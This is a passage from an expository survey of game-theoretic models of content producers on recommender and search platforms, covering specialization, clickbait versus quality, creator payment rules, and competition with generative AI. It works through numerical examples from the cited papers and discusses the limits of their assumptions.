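Since A/B tests cannot show how producers will adapt, Hron and colleagues propose using the exposure game to audit recommenders. A platform would train its new recommender, compute what producers would make in equilibrium, and check whether it wants that content. To demonstrate this, they trained recommenders on data from 943 users of the film-rating site MovieLens and 13,698 users of the music service LastFM. They let 10 or 100 simulated producers adjust one new item each, in small steps, until no small change would bring any producer more exposure.

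At a temperature of 1, the simulated producers converged on the same content, as the theory predicts, regardless of the number of producers or embedding dimensions. At lower temperatures, only small clusters formed. Hron and colleagues suspect that the procedure created some of these clusters, because two producers who reach the same point move together from then on.

The audit also looked for differences by gender. On MovieLens, where men made up 71% of users, the equilibrium content favored men's predicted tastes more strongly with 50 dimensions than with 3. On LastFM, more dimensions favored content resembling that of male artists. Engineers might add dimensions to predict tastes more precisely without considering how this will affect what producers make.

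Hron and colleagues simulated these incentives using predicted ratings rather than real reactions, and did not compare the equilibrium content with what filmmakers or musicians later made. Their search for equilibria also stopped once no producer could gain from a small change, so a producer might still have gained from switching genres entirely.

### When producers specialize

Jagadeesan and colleagues let producers choose quality as well as genre. The direction of an item's embedding p is its genre, and the length ‖p‖ is its quality. The ranker shows each user the item whose embedding has the highest inner product with the user's own. A producer's payoff is the number of users it wins minus a production cost of ‖p‖^β. Doubling an item's quality multiplies its cost by 2^β, so cost rises faster with quality when β is higher.

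In an example with two users, one at (1, 0) wants drama and the other at (0, 1) wants comedy. An item worth v to both must be at (v, v). Its length is √2·v, so it costs (√2·v)^β = 2^(β/2)·v^β to produce. Two specialized items, at (v, 0) and (0, v), cost v^β each, or 2v^β together.

| β | One item for both users | Two specialized items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41v | 2v |
| 2 | 2v² | 2v² |
| 4 | 4v⁴ | 2v⁴ |

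The costs are equal when 2^(β/2) = 2, so β = 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this is also the threshold for specialization. For these two users, an equilibrium in which all producers make the same genre exists if β is at most 2, and every symmetric equilibrium contains several genres if β is greater than 2.

This comparison gives the right answer even though no producer makes both specialized items. Suppose everyone makes blends of drama and comedy. In such an equilibrium, a producer's chance of winning a user is proportional to the value offered to that user, raised to the power β. A producer who spends the same money on pure drama offers the drama fan √2 times as much value, which multiplies the chance of winning that fan by 2^(β/2), but gives up the comedy fan. If a blend has a 10% chance of winning each user, it wins 0.2 users on average. With β = 4, pure drama wins 0.4, so the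 producer gains by switching. With β = 1, pure drama wins only 0.14, so the producer does better with the blend.

The switch happens at a higher β when users have similar tastes. For two equal groups whose tastes differ by an angle θ, the threshold is β = 2/(1 − cos θ). This is 2 at a right angle and 4 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as the tastes converge. The threshold also depends on how the costs of an item's dimensions combine. If producers paid only for an item's strongest dimension, adding comedy to a drama would be free and a single genre could persist at any β. The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume the form of the cost, so the threshold of 2 can't be applied to real filmmakers without knowing how their costs rise with quality.

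### Why specialists can make a profit

In this model, no equilibrium has every producer making one fixed item, because a producer in a tie could win the user by improving its item slightly. Producers must therefore randomize. With one user and two producers, each picks its quality at random, with probability q^β of falling below any level q. An item of quality q then wins the user with probability q^β and costs q^β to make, so its expected profit is zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that profit is zero in every equilibrium with a single genre.

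With several genres, producers can make a profit. Suppose β = 4 and two producers compete for a drama fan and a comedy fan. In equilibrium, each spends 0.5 on an item somewhere between pure drama and pure comedy, chosen at random. Each producer wins one user on average, which leaves a profit of 0.5. To be certain of winning both users, a producer would have to make one item that matches both the best drama and the best comedy the other might make. That would cost 2, the combined value of the two users, so neither producer can profitably drive the other out. At β = 2 this protection disappears and the profit falls to zero.

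The items in this example include blends of drama and comedy. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with two equal groups of users and a finite number of producers, an equilibrium contains either one genre or, because producers use a whole range of blends, infinitely many. They treat the number of producers as fixed, but if profits attracted new creators to a platform, competition within each genre would increase.

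### When the ranker diversifies its results

A search engine can also promote variety directly by ranking a page lower if the pages above it already cover the same material. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how publishers respond. In its model, a query has several aspects. For example, someone who types "iphone" may want to know about prices or colors. Publishers can place their pages anywhere in the space of aspects, and they know exactly how the ranker works.

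One common method, xQuAD, gives extra credit for covering aspects that the pages above have covered poorly. Suppose half of users want an aspect at point 0 and half want one at point 1, and a page's relevance to an aspect is 1 minus the squared distance to it. A page at 0.5 scores 0.75 on both aspects, while a page at 0 scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, an average of 0.5. Once a page at 0.5 is at the top, both aspects are equally well covered, so the best page for second place is another page at 0.5. Reinman and colleagues prove that whenever the aspects are spread symmetrically, every publisher's best choice is the same average page, whatever the others do.

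This result depends on the generous score given to a halfway page. A page half about prices and half about colors might help nobody much. If it scored only 0.25 on each aspect, a page devoted to one aspect would have a higher average. If more users want one aspect than the other, there may be no stable outcome. Reinman and colleagues give an example with three publishers in which 75% of users want one aspect and 25% want the other.

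Another method, xMMR, rewards pages for differing from those ranked above them. In this model, the publisher of an exact copy that ranks below the original earns nothing. With two publishers, the outcome is stable and the pages differ. In the example with aspects at 0 and 1, one publishes the halfway page, and the other does best with a page near 0.1 or 0.9. With three, a stable outcome is no longer certain, and the publishers may keep rewriting their pages.

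Reinman and colleagues therefore propose utility-induced ranking, which scores each page by the value it would add for users in the next free place, given the pages above it. In their model, publishers earn this same value. An equilibrium then always exists, in which the first publisher makes the best possible page, the second makes the page that adds most to it, and so on. The pages differ if users value novelty, but they are still identical if users value coverage and the aspects are symmetric. The proof assumes that publishers earn what users gain, so it does not cover a site that earns the same from every visit regardless of what the visitor learns.

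### What the models take for granted

Full control over embeddings is a strong assumption, because a director can add jokes to a film but does not know where in a 50-dimensional space the recommender will place it. Hron and colleagues argue that popular YouTube creators can partly make up for this with detailed audience statistics, trial and error, and observation of other creators. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that publishers tend to imitate pages that have ranked well, because the rankings are their only clue to a secret ranking rule. This imitation may lead producers to make similar content even where a fully informed producer would specialize.

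Producers in these models also know what users want and what their competitors can do. This is fairly realistic for a choice between football and chess, because anyone can look up which searches are popular and which videos already exist. Producers are much less likely to find the exact blends of drama and comedy that an equilibrium in a continuous space requires. The prediction that a small minority may go unserved is therefore more plausible than the prediction of infinitely many genres.

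The users are also fixed, meaning they don't leave, change their tastes or search differently. If two producers make only football, the 30 chess fans stay on the platform, available to any producer who returns to chess. On a real platform, some of them would leave, which would give producers even less reason to make chess videos. A temporary shortage could then become permanent. But users can also reduce the harm by adapting, for instance by typing a more specific query when the usual one stops working.

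Finally, these models assume that the ranker stays the same while producers adapt. On a real platform, retraining can move the embeddings of users and items and so change which content producers benefit from making. A chess channel might lose its audience after an update without having changed its videos. The equilibria in this section describe where producers would end up if the platform kept its ranker unchanged for long enough.

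## Theory of engagement ranking, clickbait and creator rewards

In most of the models so far, an item scores well because users like it. But feeds rank items by predicted engagement, and a misleading headline can attract clicks while annoying the people who click. Creators can therefore raise their scores with better content or with clickbait, and a platform that wants good content has to consider how they will combine the two.

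### A game with quality and gaming

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose how much quality q and how much gaming g to put into an item. Both raise engagement, but quality makes the item better for users and gaming makes it worse. On Twitter, for example, a writer can get reposts by taking the time to check facts or by adding a few offensive words, and the ranker counts both kinds of repost equally. Users know an item's value to them and ignore it if that value is negative. The ranker shows each user the most engaging item that the user would not ignore.

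Suppose two creators compete for an audience of identical users, which is worth 1 to the winner. An item with quality q and gaming g has an engagement of q + g and a value to each user of q − g. It costs q + kg to make, where k is below 1 because gaming is cheaper than quality. If k is 0.5, a creator can spend 0.5 on an item with q = 0.4 and g = 0.2, which has an engagement of 0.6. The same money would buy q = g = 0.33 and an engagement of 0.67. Creators therefore replace quality with gaming until g equals q, because users would leave if an item's value to them were negative.

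An item of quality q now costs (1 + k)q. As in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, a creator who always made the same item would be easy to beat, so both creators randomize. In equilibrium, every quality between 0 and 1/(1 + k) is equally likely. An item of quality q beats the rival's with probability (1 + k)q, which equals its cost, so every quality in this range is equally profitable. Users see the better of the two items, and its quality averages two-thirds of the maximum, or (2/3)/(1 + k).

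| Cost of gaming, k | Average quality users see | Winner's spending on quality | Winner's spending on gaming | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0 |

Making gaming more expensive thus lowers quality. The audience is worth the same at every k, so creators compete until they have spent the same amount, whatever k is. They still need as much gaming as quality to win, so when gaming costs more, less is left to spend on quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens with any number of creators, as long as users are identical and costs are linear as they are here. A ranker that could score quality alone would get 0.67 at any k.

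They conclude that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking formula, because creators would no longer have to spend effort working out how to game it. By that reasoning, X's release of its weights should have helped. But in this example, creators always add gaming until it cancels out the quality, so users gain nothing from the better content (last column of the table).

The conclusion also depends on users recognizing gaming before they consume an item. Readers of the headline "Your library may close in June" could not tell it was misleading until they clicked. If users never noticed gaming in time, creators would not have to compensate for it with quality. They would spend only on gaming while it was cheaper than quality, and switch to quality once k rose above 1. A platform would then be right to make gaming as expensive as possible.

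### When random recommendation is better for users

Now suppose that gaming is free and that an item made without effort is worth 0.5 to users, so an item's value is q − g + 0.5. Under engagement ranking, creators raise g to q + 0.5, and users again get 0. If the platform instead picks at random among acceptable items, effort brings no extra audience, so creators make effortless items and users get 0.5.

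| Ranking rule | Average quality | Average gaming | Value to users | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 | 1.83 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

Creators do better work under engagement ranking than under random recommendation, but they also add so much gaming that users would prefer the effortless items. If gaming takes no effort, creators under random recommendation have no reason to avoid it either, although the table is based on the assumption that they avoid it. They do have a reason if it takes a little effort. At k = 0.1, random recommendation still gives users 0.5, while engagement ranking gives them less than 0.001.

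Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendation is better for users than engagement ranking whenever users are identical and effortless content has some value to them. The assumption that effortless content has value may be realistic for holiday photos, but it's hard to believe for medical advice. If such content is worth nothing, user welfare is 0 under both rules. With two groups of users who differ in how much gaming they tolerate, engagement ranking is better for users in some cases and worse in others.

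### When engagement ranking reduces engagement

A platform that earns its money from advertising might accept all this, because engagement in the table is almost three times as high under engagement ranking as under quality ranking. Engagement ranking never produces less engagement than quality ranking when users are identical, but it can when there are different kinds of users.

Suppose that gaming takes no effort and that an item with zero quality and no gaming is worth 1 to every user. Half of the users reject any item with gaming in it. The others lose 2 for each unit of gaming, so they accept up to (1 + q)/2 units in an item of quality q. A creator can make an honest item that everyone accepts or a heavily gamed one that attracts only the tolerant half. In equilibrium, each creator makes each kind half of the time. Creators put little effort into either kind, because a gamed item can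 win only half of the users and an honest one loses the tolerant half to any gamed rival. Quality never exceeds 0.5 in honest items or 0.25 in gamed ones.

Under engagement ranking, users see an average quality of about 0.20, counting those who find nothing acceptable as 0, and average engagement is 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality alone, both creators would make honest items and compete for the whole audience. Quality and engagement would then both average 0.67. Engagement ranking gets the most engagement from items that already exist, but it does worse here because it changes which items creators make. An A/B test would miss that change.

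Platforms cannot observe quality directly, so Immorlica and colleagues treat ranking by quality as an ideal. They suggest that a platform could approximate it by asking some users what they thought of the content.

### A test on Twitter data

In this model, an item with more gaming needs more quality to keep its users, so gaming and quality rise together when users are identical. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in an earlier survey, in which 1,730 Twitter users answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in a chronological one. They measured quality by the number of likes and gaming by readers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry the tweet's author seemed.

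| Rank correlation between anger and likes | All tweets | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and all but the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that they may be weak because different readers rate anger differently.

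The larger problem is that the measure of quality, likes, is itself a form of engagement. Angry tweets may get more likes because anger attracts attention, even if nobody put extra work into them. Many of the other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, were also correlated with likes. That would make sense if people respond to emotional tweets in general, and it has little to do with clickbait that needs good content to support it. The data are compatible with the model but provide very little support for it. A better test would need a separate measure of quality, such as fact-checkers' ratings of the same tweets.

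### Why some models are more favorable

Other researchers have found that competition for engagement serves users well. In simulations by Acharya and colleagues, users did best when the ranker showed them the closest matches, and making recommendations more random left both users and producers worse off. Producers in their model cannot game the ranker, and a producer's payoff from a user equals the user's benefit from the item.

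*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption and proves a limit on how much users can lose. In its model, the platform shows each user the K most relevant items. The user then chooses the item with the highest sum of relevance and random noise, which represents things the ranker cannot predict, such as the user's mood. Each creator's reward is the total satisfaction of the users who choose their item.

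Yao and colleagues state the limit as a price of anarchy, the measure that Ben Basat and colleagues applied to search. It divides the best possible total by the total in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 2 means that users may lose half. Their definition of equilibrium is broad enough to cover creators who learn by trial and error. It requires only that no creator would have done better, on average, by always making the same kind of item.

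The price of anarchy in this model is W*/W, where W is users' total satisfaction in equilibrium and W* is the highest possible total. It is always below 2. To see why it cannot be higher, suppose a creator switched to the item they would make in the plan that achieves W*. They would earn at least as much as the new item adds to users' satisfaction. No creator gains by switching, so creators' current earnings must total at least the sum of these additions. That sum is at least W* − W, because total satisfaction would be at least W* if all the items in the best plan joined the current ones. Creators earn exactly what users gain, so their current earnings total W. Therefore W is at least W* − W, and W* is at most 2W.

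With longer lists and noisier choices, a creator earns more than their item adds, because some of the item's audience would have been nearly as happy with another item on the list. This tightens the limit, which is approximately 1 + 1/((1 + β) log K) for large K and a large noise level β, so the possible loss shrinks slowly toward zero. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives a limit of 1.52 for a list of five items, 1.30 for twenty and 1.19 for a hundred, so users could lose 16% of the best possible total even with a hundred items.

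The simulated losses were often much smaller. Yao and colleagues used data from 6,040 MovieLens users and let simulated creators learn which films to make. With five creators who tried something random a tenth of the time, the average outcome was about 10% below the best one found, and with 100 creators it was about 2% below. When the five creators experimented very little or almost all the time, the loss to users was about a third. The true losses may be larger, because the researchers could only estimate the best possible outcome.

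The result depends on how creators earn their money. Suppose 80 casual viewers each get 0.1 satisfaction from any light clip, and 30 enthusiasts each get 1 from a technical tutorial and nothing from a clip. One creator can only make clips, while another can make either. If both make clips, they split the casual viewers evenly. A platform that pays by the view therefore gives the second creator 40 for a clip and 30 for a tutorial, so both make clips, and total satisfaction is 8. If the platform pays by satisfaction, the second creator earns 4 for a clip and 30 for a tutorial, so they make the tutorial and the total rises to 38. The price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total that creators' own choices produce, is therefore 4.75 when the platform pays by the view. It would be higher if casual viewers enjoyed clips less, and Yao and colleagues prove that it can be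 arbitrarily large.

This also explains why their result does not contradict the clickbait model. Yao and colleagues use "engagement" to mean a creator's benefit to users, which corresponds to q − g in the clickbait model, while Immorlica and colleagues use it to mean what the platform counts, q + g. With free gaming and a baseline of 0.5, the average winning item had an engagement of 1.83 by the platform's count and gave users no benefit. The proof that W* is at most 2W fails in that game because creators' earnings do not equal users' gains. Yao and colleagues call this equality one of their two crucial assumptions, and leave open what happens when creators' rewards and users' satisfaction are related but not identical.

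A platform that pays for watch time or clicks is somewhere between the two models. How much users lose depends on how well those measures reflect satisfaction, which can't be determined from either model.

### Rewards that fall when a topic is crowded

Even a platform that measures satisfaction perfectly can reward creators in the wrong way. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies payment rules that give better items higher rewards and never reduce the total payment to creators when one of them improves. Paying per view and paying by satisfaction both fit this description.

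Suppose ten creators can each cover one topic, and users read only the top item. Of 20 users, 11 want football and the other nine each want a different niche topic. If all ten creators cover football and the platform pays one unit per view, each earns 1.1 units. A creator who switched to a niche would earn 1, so everyone stays, and the platform serves 11 users instead of 20. When there are many creators and half of the users want the popular topic, any payment rule of this kind loses about half of the possible total. If users read the top K items, the loss is at least about 1/(K + 1) of that total.

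The proposed remedy makes each creator's reward depend on the items ranked below theirs. One version pays each of the top K creators the difference between their score and the score of the best item that missed the list. With K = 1, a lone football creator earns 11. If a second creator makes an equally good football video, both earn nothing, so the second creator is better off with a niche topic. Every equilibrium then has one creator on each topic and serves all 20 users. Creators still earn more when they improve their items, but one creator's improvement can now reduce the platform's total payout. The Shapley mediator of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz belongs to the same family of rules.

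With the right weights, any switch that raises a creator's payoff raises total welfare by the same amount. Creators who keep making profitable switches will therefore reach an equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium maximizes total welfare. But they can settle in a worse one. Suppose one creator's videos would be worth 10 on football and 9 on chess, while a rival's would be worth 9 on football and 1 on chess. If the first creator covers football and the rival covers chess, the total is 11. Swapping topics would raise it to 18, but neither gains by moving alone. The first creator would earn 9 − 1 = 8 from chess instead of 10 from football, and the rival would earn nothing from football instead of 1 from chess.

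The method also assumes that the platform's scores are accurate, so if clickbait raises a score, it raises the reward too. In the football example, the rule pays one creator 11 times as much as each of the others, which might be hard to defend to the people making niche videos.

### Rewarding quality over time

Creators keep uploading new work, and platforms judge them partly on their past work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when a platform uses this record to learn whom to recommend. It examines two standard learning methods, Hedge and EXP3, which recommend creators more often if their past content did well. The learning rate determines how strongly one more good item affects future recommendations, and engineers commonly lower it as the record grows.

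This is sensible if creators' quality is fixed, but it gives them less reason to put in effort. Suppose effort x lowers a creator's payoff by x², and creators value an audience one period from now at 90% of its value today. For Hedge, Hu and colleagues' result implies that equilibrium effort is at most about nine times the learning rate. If the learning rate is 1/√t after t periods, this limit is 0.9 after 100 periods, 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.009 after a million. A creator with a long record gains too little from another good video to justify the work.

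Their simplest remedy is for the platform to permanently stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a quality threshold. With two creators, the threshold can be almost 0.67. Work of that quality costs a creator 0.45, which equals the value of keeping half of the next period's audience (0.9 × 0.5). If the threshold were higher, creators would do better to make something worthless, get an audience for one last period and be banned. With ten creators, each gets only a tenth of the audience, so the threshold has to fall to 0.3.

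The platform can get more effort from creators by reducing this competition. If it promised the entire audience to one of the ten creators, it could demand a quality of 0.95. When users have different tastes, it can give each creator a separate standard and group of users, which also encourages specialization. It then recommends creators according to the standards it set for them, and checks their work only to decide whether they may stay.

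To set these thresholds, the platform has to know how much effort costs creators and how much they care about the future. Hu and colleagues also assume that the platform sees the quality of every item, including those it did not recommend, and that creators plan all their work in advance. A real creator may make one bad video by accident, and a permanent ban for that would be severe. If the platform measured engagement instead of quality, creators could meet the threshold with clickbait.

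### Rewarding variety

Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, argue that reordering a list for variety doesn't change which items are available. They propose that platforms instead train the ranker to reward creators with higher scores, rather than cash, for making different things.

In this model, the platform represents users and items as directions in a space of tastes. Each creator moves their item toward the average of the users who might see it, but incurs a penalty for moving. Suppose two restaurants offer the same food, so their items point in the same direction. If the platform represents both audiences alike, the restaurants make the same changes and remain identical. If it instead places one audience's average 45 degrees to the left of the restaurants' shared direction and the other's 45 degrees to the right, a moderate penalty leads each restaurant to move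 halfway toward its audience, and they end up 45 degrees apart. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means at right angles, their diversity rises from 0 to 0.29, so a user who might see both restaurants can choose between different food.

The platform has some freedom to encourage variety because many representations of a user produce nearly the same ranking. Eilat and Rosenfeld's method chooses the representations that lead to the most varied content while keeping the ranking accurate to a set level, and it takes creators' expected responses into account during training. In tests on artificial data and on Yelp restaurants, the method made content more varied, while ordinary retraining could reduce variety.

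The restaurants in the data were real, but the researchers simulated their responses. Real owners might not respond as the model assumes, because they might not understand what raises their scores. The scores are also no longer the platform's best estimate of what users want. An owner who follows them could spend money on a new menu that suits the platform's goal of variety better than it suits the restaurant's own customers.

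### When content helps other creators

When creators write with AI tools that learn from or look up other people's work, one creator's effort can improve another's content. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) finds that, in this case, two common rules for dividing a platform's attention, giving it all to the best item or sharing it in proportion to quality, can leave creators without a stable outcome.

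Suppose two creators each choose an effort between 0 and 1. The quality of a creator's item is x(0.5 + 0.5y), where x is their own effort and y is the other's. Full effort costs the first creator 0.3 and the second 0.6, and the whole audience is worth 1. If the better item gets the whole audience, the creator who works harder gets it, and no pair of efforts is stable. When both make full effort, they split the audience, and the second loses money because half the audience is worth 0.5 and the effort costs 0.6. If the second stops working, the first can win with almost no effort, but then the second can overtake with slightly more.

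Ohayon and colleagues propose giving each creator a share of attention equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the quality of their work. The platform keeps the rest, which it can fill with AI-generated content, for instance. In the example, full effort by both creators is stable when their maximum shares are 0.35 and 0.65. Each produces work of quality 1 and makes a profit of 0.05. A creator no longer loses attention when the other improves, and benefits from the other's work.

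They prove that this rule always has an equilibrium that is at least as good for every creator, and for total quality, as any other. But creators may not reach it. In the example, both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can cover their costs if the other contributes nothing. The platform also has to give the larger share to the creator with the higher costs, who may be tempted to exaggerate them.

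Finding the best shares is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm is likely to get close in every case. For large networks in which creators help each other at random, Ohayon and colleagues show that a simple method almost always comes close to the best total. The platform selects as many of the lowest-cost creators as the available traffic allows and gives each just enough to make their effort worthwhile. The model also assumes that total traffic is fixed and that one creator's effort never makes another's less productive. The second assumption may fail when two people cover the same subject. If an AI tool can already draw on one thorough bicycle repair guide, work on a second guide may add very little.

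## Theory of markets in which AI makes content cheap

The models so far mostly assume that the cost of making content is fixed. Generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, sharply lowers that cost for anyone who uses it. This affects how much content competes for an audience, who enters the competition, and what a person earns from careful work. AI systems also depend on the human work they compete with, because they are trained on it.

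### A human creator and a cheaper rival

Two creators compete for an audience worth 100. Each creator's share of the audience equals their share of all the content, measured in units that account for both quantity and quality. Economists call this a Tullock contest. At first, each unit costs either creator 1 to make. Then one creator starts using AI, which lowers their cost per unit to 0.25. Later, a third creator who also uses AI enters.

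| | Human's output | Each rival's output | Human's share of audience | Human's profit | Each rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival works by hand | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Rival uses AI | 16 | 64 | 20% | 4 | 64 |
| Two rivals use AI | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 | 25 |

Against one AI user, the human makes less content, because an extra unit attracts fewer people when there is more content around it. The human's profit is then 4, so if keeping a channel going costs 5, the human leaves. Against two AI users, the human stops even without that cost, because the first unit would bring in 0.5 and cost 1 to make. The AI users each end up with a profit of 25, the same as the two creators earned by hand, because competition cancels out their savings. Four times as much content now competes for the same audience.

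Whether users gain depends on how the extra content affects them. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) assumes that AI content harms consumers through "information pollution", which grows with the volume of that content. If the harm is large enough, a fall in the cost of AI production lowers total welfare even though prices also fall. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, and the proof doesn't show whether the harm is that large in real markets.

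### When the AI learns from its rivals

The AI users in the table could produce as much as they liked, whatever the human did. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead ties the AI's output on a topic to the amount of human content on it. If humans make s units, the AI makes αsᵇ, where α measures how efficiently it uses data. The exponent b is between 0 and 1, so more human content increases the AI's output, but usually by less and less.

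With α = 4 and b = 0.5, two human creators with a cost of 1 each make 18 units each, and the AI makes 4 × √36 = 24. The humans keep 60% of the audience and earn a profit of 12 each, about half of what they would earn without the AI. Raising α would reduce their output further, but never to zero. If they made almost nothing, the AI would have almost nothing to learn from, so a little human work would earn more than it cost.

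Yao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if, as human content increases, the AI's output grows at least as fast as the audience. They also prove that when the audience and the number of creators are large, the AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor. They interpret this as symbiosis, which is generous, because with α = 10 and the other settings from their simulations, the limit still allows human output to fall by almost nine-tenths.

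Coexistence also depends on the AI learning only from what humans make now, but a real system keeps what it learned from old work. If the AI in the example could supply 100 units from an archive, neither human could recover the cost of a single unit. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models the competition over time and concludes that human creation eventually stops on every topic. The human's best plan is to delay that point and earn as much as possible before then.

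### When everyone can use AI

Yao and colleagues also let every creator choose between working by hand and using AI for free. If there is a single topic, and the AI's output and the audience grow fast enough as human content increases, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the others work by hand. As the number of creators grows relative to the audience, the share who use AI approaches 100%, and only a few of the most efficient still work by hand.

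With several topics, there may be no equilibrium. When creator A switches to AI, creator B faces stiffer competition and makes less content. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to working by hand. This gives B a reason to try AI, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed.

In the simulations, a stronger AI reduced the total output and earnings of human creators but raised the average for those who did not switch to AI, sometimes above what AI users earned. Part of that rise occurred because the least efficient creators switched, which raises the average among the rest even if none of them does better. The remaining creators also faced less competition.

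Another simulation had five topics with audiences ranging from 10 to 200. Human creators favored the popular topics while the AI was weak, and shifted toward niche topics once it passed a certain strength. The AI is strongest where humans have already made the most content, so niche topics offer some protection from it.

### Why the mix of content changes

AI content may also differ in kind from human content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where creators' tastes have the same distribution as users' tastes. A creator can make an item to their own taste by hand, at a cost, or take a random item from an AI model for free. Items in styles that are scarce relative to demand earn more, because an item's earnings are proportional to (p/q)ᵃ, where p is the share of users who want its style, q is the share of content in that style, and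 a is between 0 and 1.

In equilibrium, no creator strictly prefers working by hand to using AI, so those who work by hand would be equally well off with AI. If all the creators of one style strictly preferred handwork, their items alone would meet the demand for that style, and random AI items would add to them, giving the style more than its share of content. Creators of any style made with AI would have to earn less than creators of this one, so that style would be even more crowded. But not every style can have more than its share. Nor can everyone work by hand, because creators would then earn the same in every style, and anyone could save the cost of handwork by switching to AI.

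The mix of content is also distorted unless the AI model exactly reproduces the distribution of users' tastes. A model that did so would still not help human creators, because everyone would use AI.

Suppose half of users want glossy pictures and half want plain ones, but the AI makes glossy pictures 90% of the time. The exponent a is 0.5, the platform keeps 85% of revenue, and making a picture by hand costs 0.15, which is what a picture earns when supply matches demand. Then only 5% of creators work by hand, all of them on plain pictures, and 14% of the content is plain.

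Chaimanowong's remedy is a fixed bonus for any item whose earnings reach a threshold. Glossy pictures are too common to earn that much, so the platform does not have to detect which items were made with AI.

| | No bonus | Most profitable bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures as a share of content | 14% | 28% |
| Creators who work by hand | 5% | 20% |
| Platform's profit per user | 0.783 | 0.802 |

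The bonus pays for itself because a better mix attracts more engagement. But it is imprecise, since 29% of the money goes to plain pictures that came from the AI. It also works only while the AI is bad at making something users want. If the AI made plain pictures 20% of the time, the platform would earn most by paying no bonus, and every creator would use AI. A bonus that is too large can leave the market without an equilibrium.

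The case for paying is stronger when future AI models learn from the platform's content. Chaimanowong simulated ten rounds of retraining with users whose tastes formed two clusters. Without a bonus, the AI's output drifted to the middle, which suited few users. The best of the bonuses tested preserved both clusters and raised the platform's total profit from 7.60 to 8.19.

These results depend on the assumption that creators can't steer the AI. If creators could get plain pictures by asking for them, much of the distortion would disappear. Chaimanowong replies that users also differ over finer details, and that at some level of detail steering takes effort too. The model doesn't cover creators who use AI as an assistant.

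### What payment can and cannot repair

Platforms can also pay creators for the use of their work as training data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a site where customers either buy creators' work or prompt an AI trained on it, as on Adobe Stock. The site sets both prices, and creators can leave and take their data with them.

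The table applies their formulas to 100 customers and two photographers. A picture that fits a customer's taste perfectly is worth $8 to that customer if it comes from the better photographer, $7 if it comes from the AI, and $6 if it comes from the weaker photographer. The AI's pictures fit every customer perfectly, but each photographer's pictures are worth less to customers with different tastes. The site pays the photographers half of the revenue from their sales and, if it pays for data, half of the AI revenue, split equally between them. It costs the weaker photographer $25 to stay.

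| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Sales by the better photographer | 30 | 5 |
| Sales by the weaker photographer | 10 | 0 |
| AI pictures | 60 | 95 |
| Better photographer's income | $75 | $185 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $25 | $166 |
| Site's profit | $520 | $351 |
| Customers' gain after paying | $50 | $1 |

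Without data payments, the site has to keep photographers' prices low enough for the weaker one to sell ten pictures and stay. When the photographers are paid, the weaker one stays for the data income, so the site can raise their prices and push customers toward the AI, which is no better or cheaper than before. Total gains rise from $670 to $703 because more customers get a picture that fits their taste, but the customers keep almost none of it.

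Payment for data therefore restores creators' incomes and keeps them supplying data, but it does not give them back an audience. It may also fail to maintain the quality of their work. The photographers in this model cannot choose how good their pictures are, so the model does not show whether a photographer without buyers would keep taking good ones. An equal split of the AI revenue gives creators little reason to keep up quality. Chaimanowong's bonus rewards new work, because an item must find an audience before it earns the bonus. The fixed shares of attention that Ohayon and colleagues propose reward quality, but only if the platform can measure it.

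### Competing to be cited

An answer engine can take a publisher's readers, but it can also send some back by citing the publisher. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, study whether publishers who keep rewriting their pages to win citations eventually stop making changes. In their model, each page is a point in a space of meanings. The system answers with a weighted average of its prior knowledge and the pages closest to the question, then cites pages close to that answer. The model penalizes publishers for moving away from their original page.

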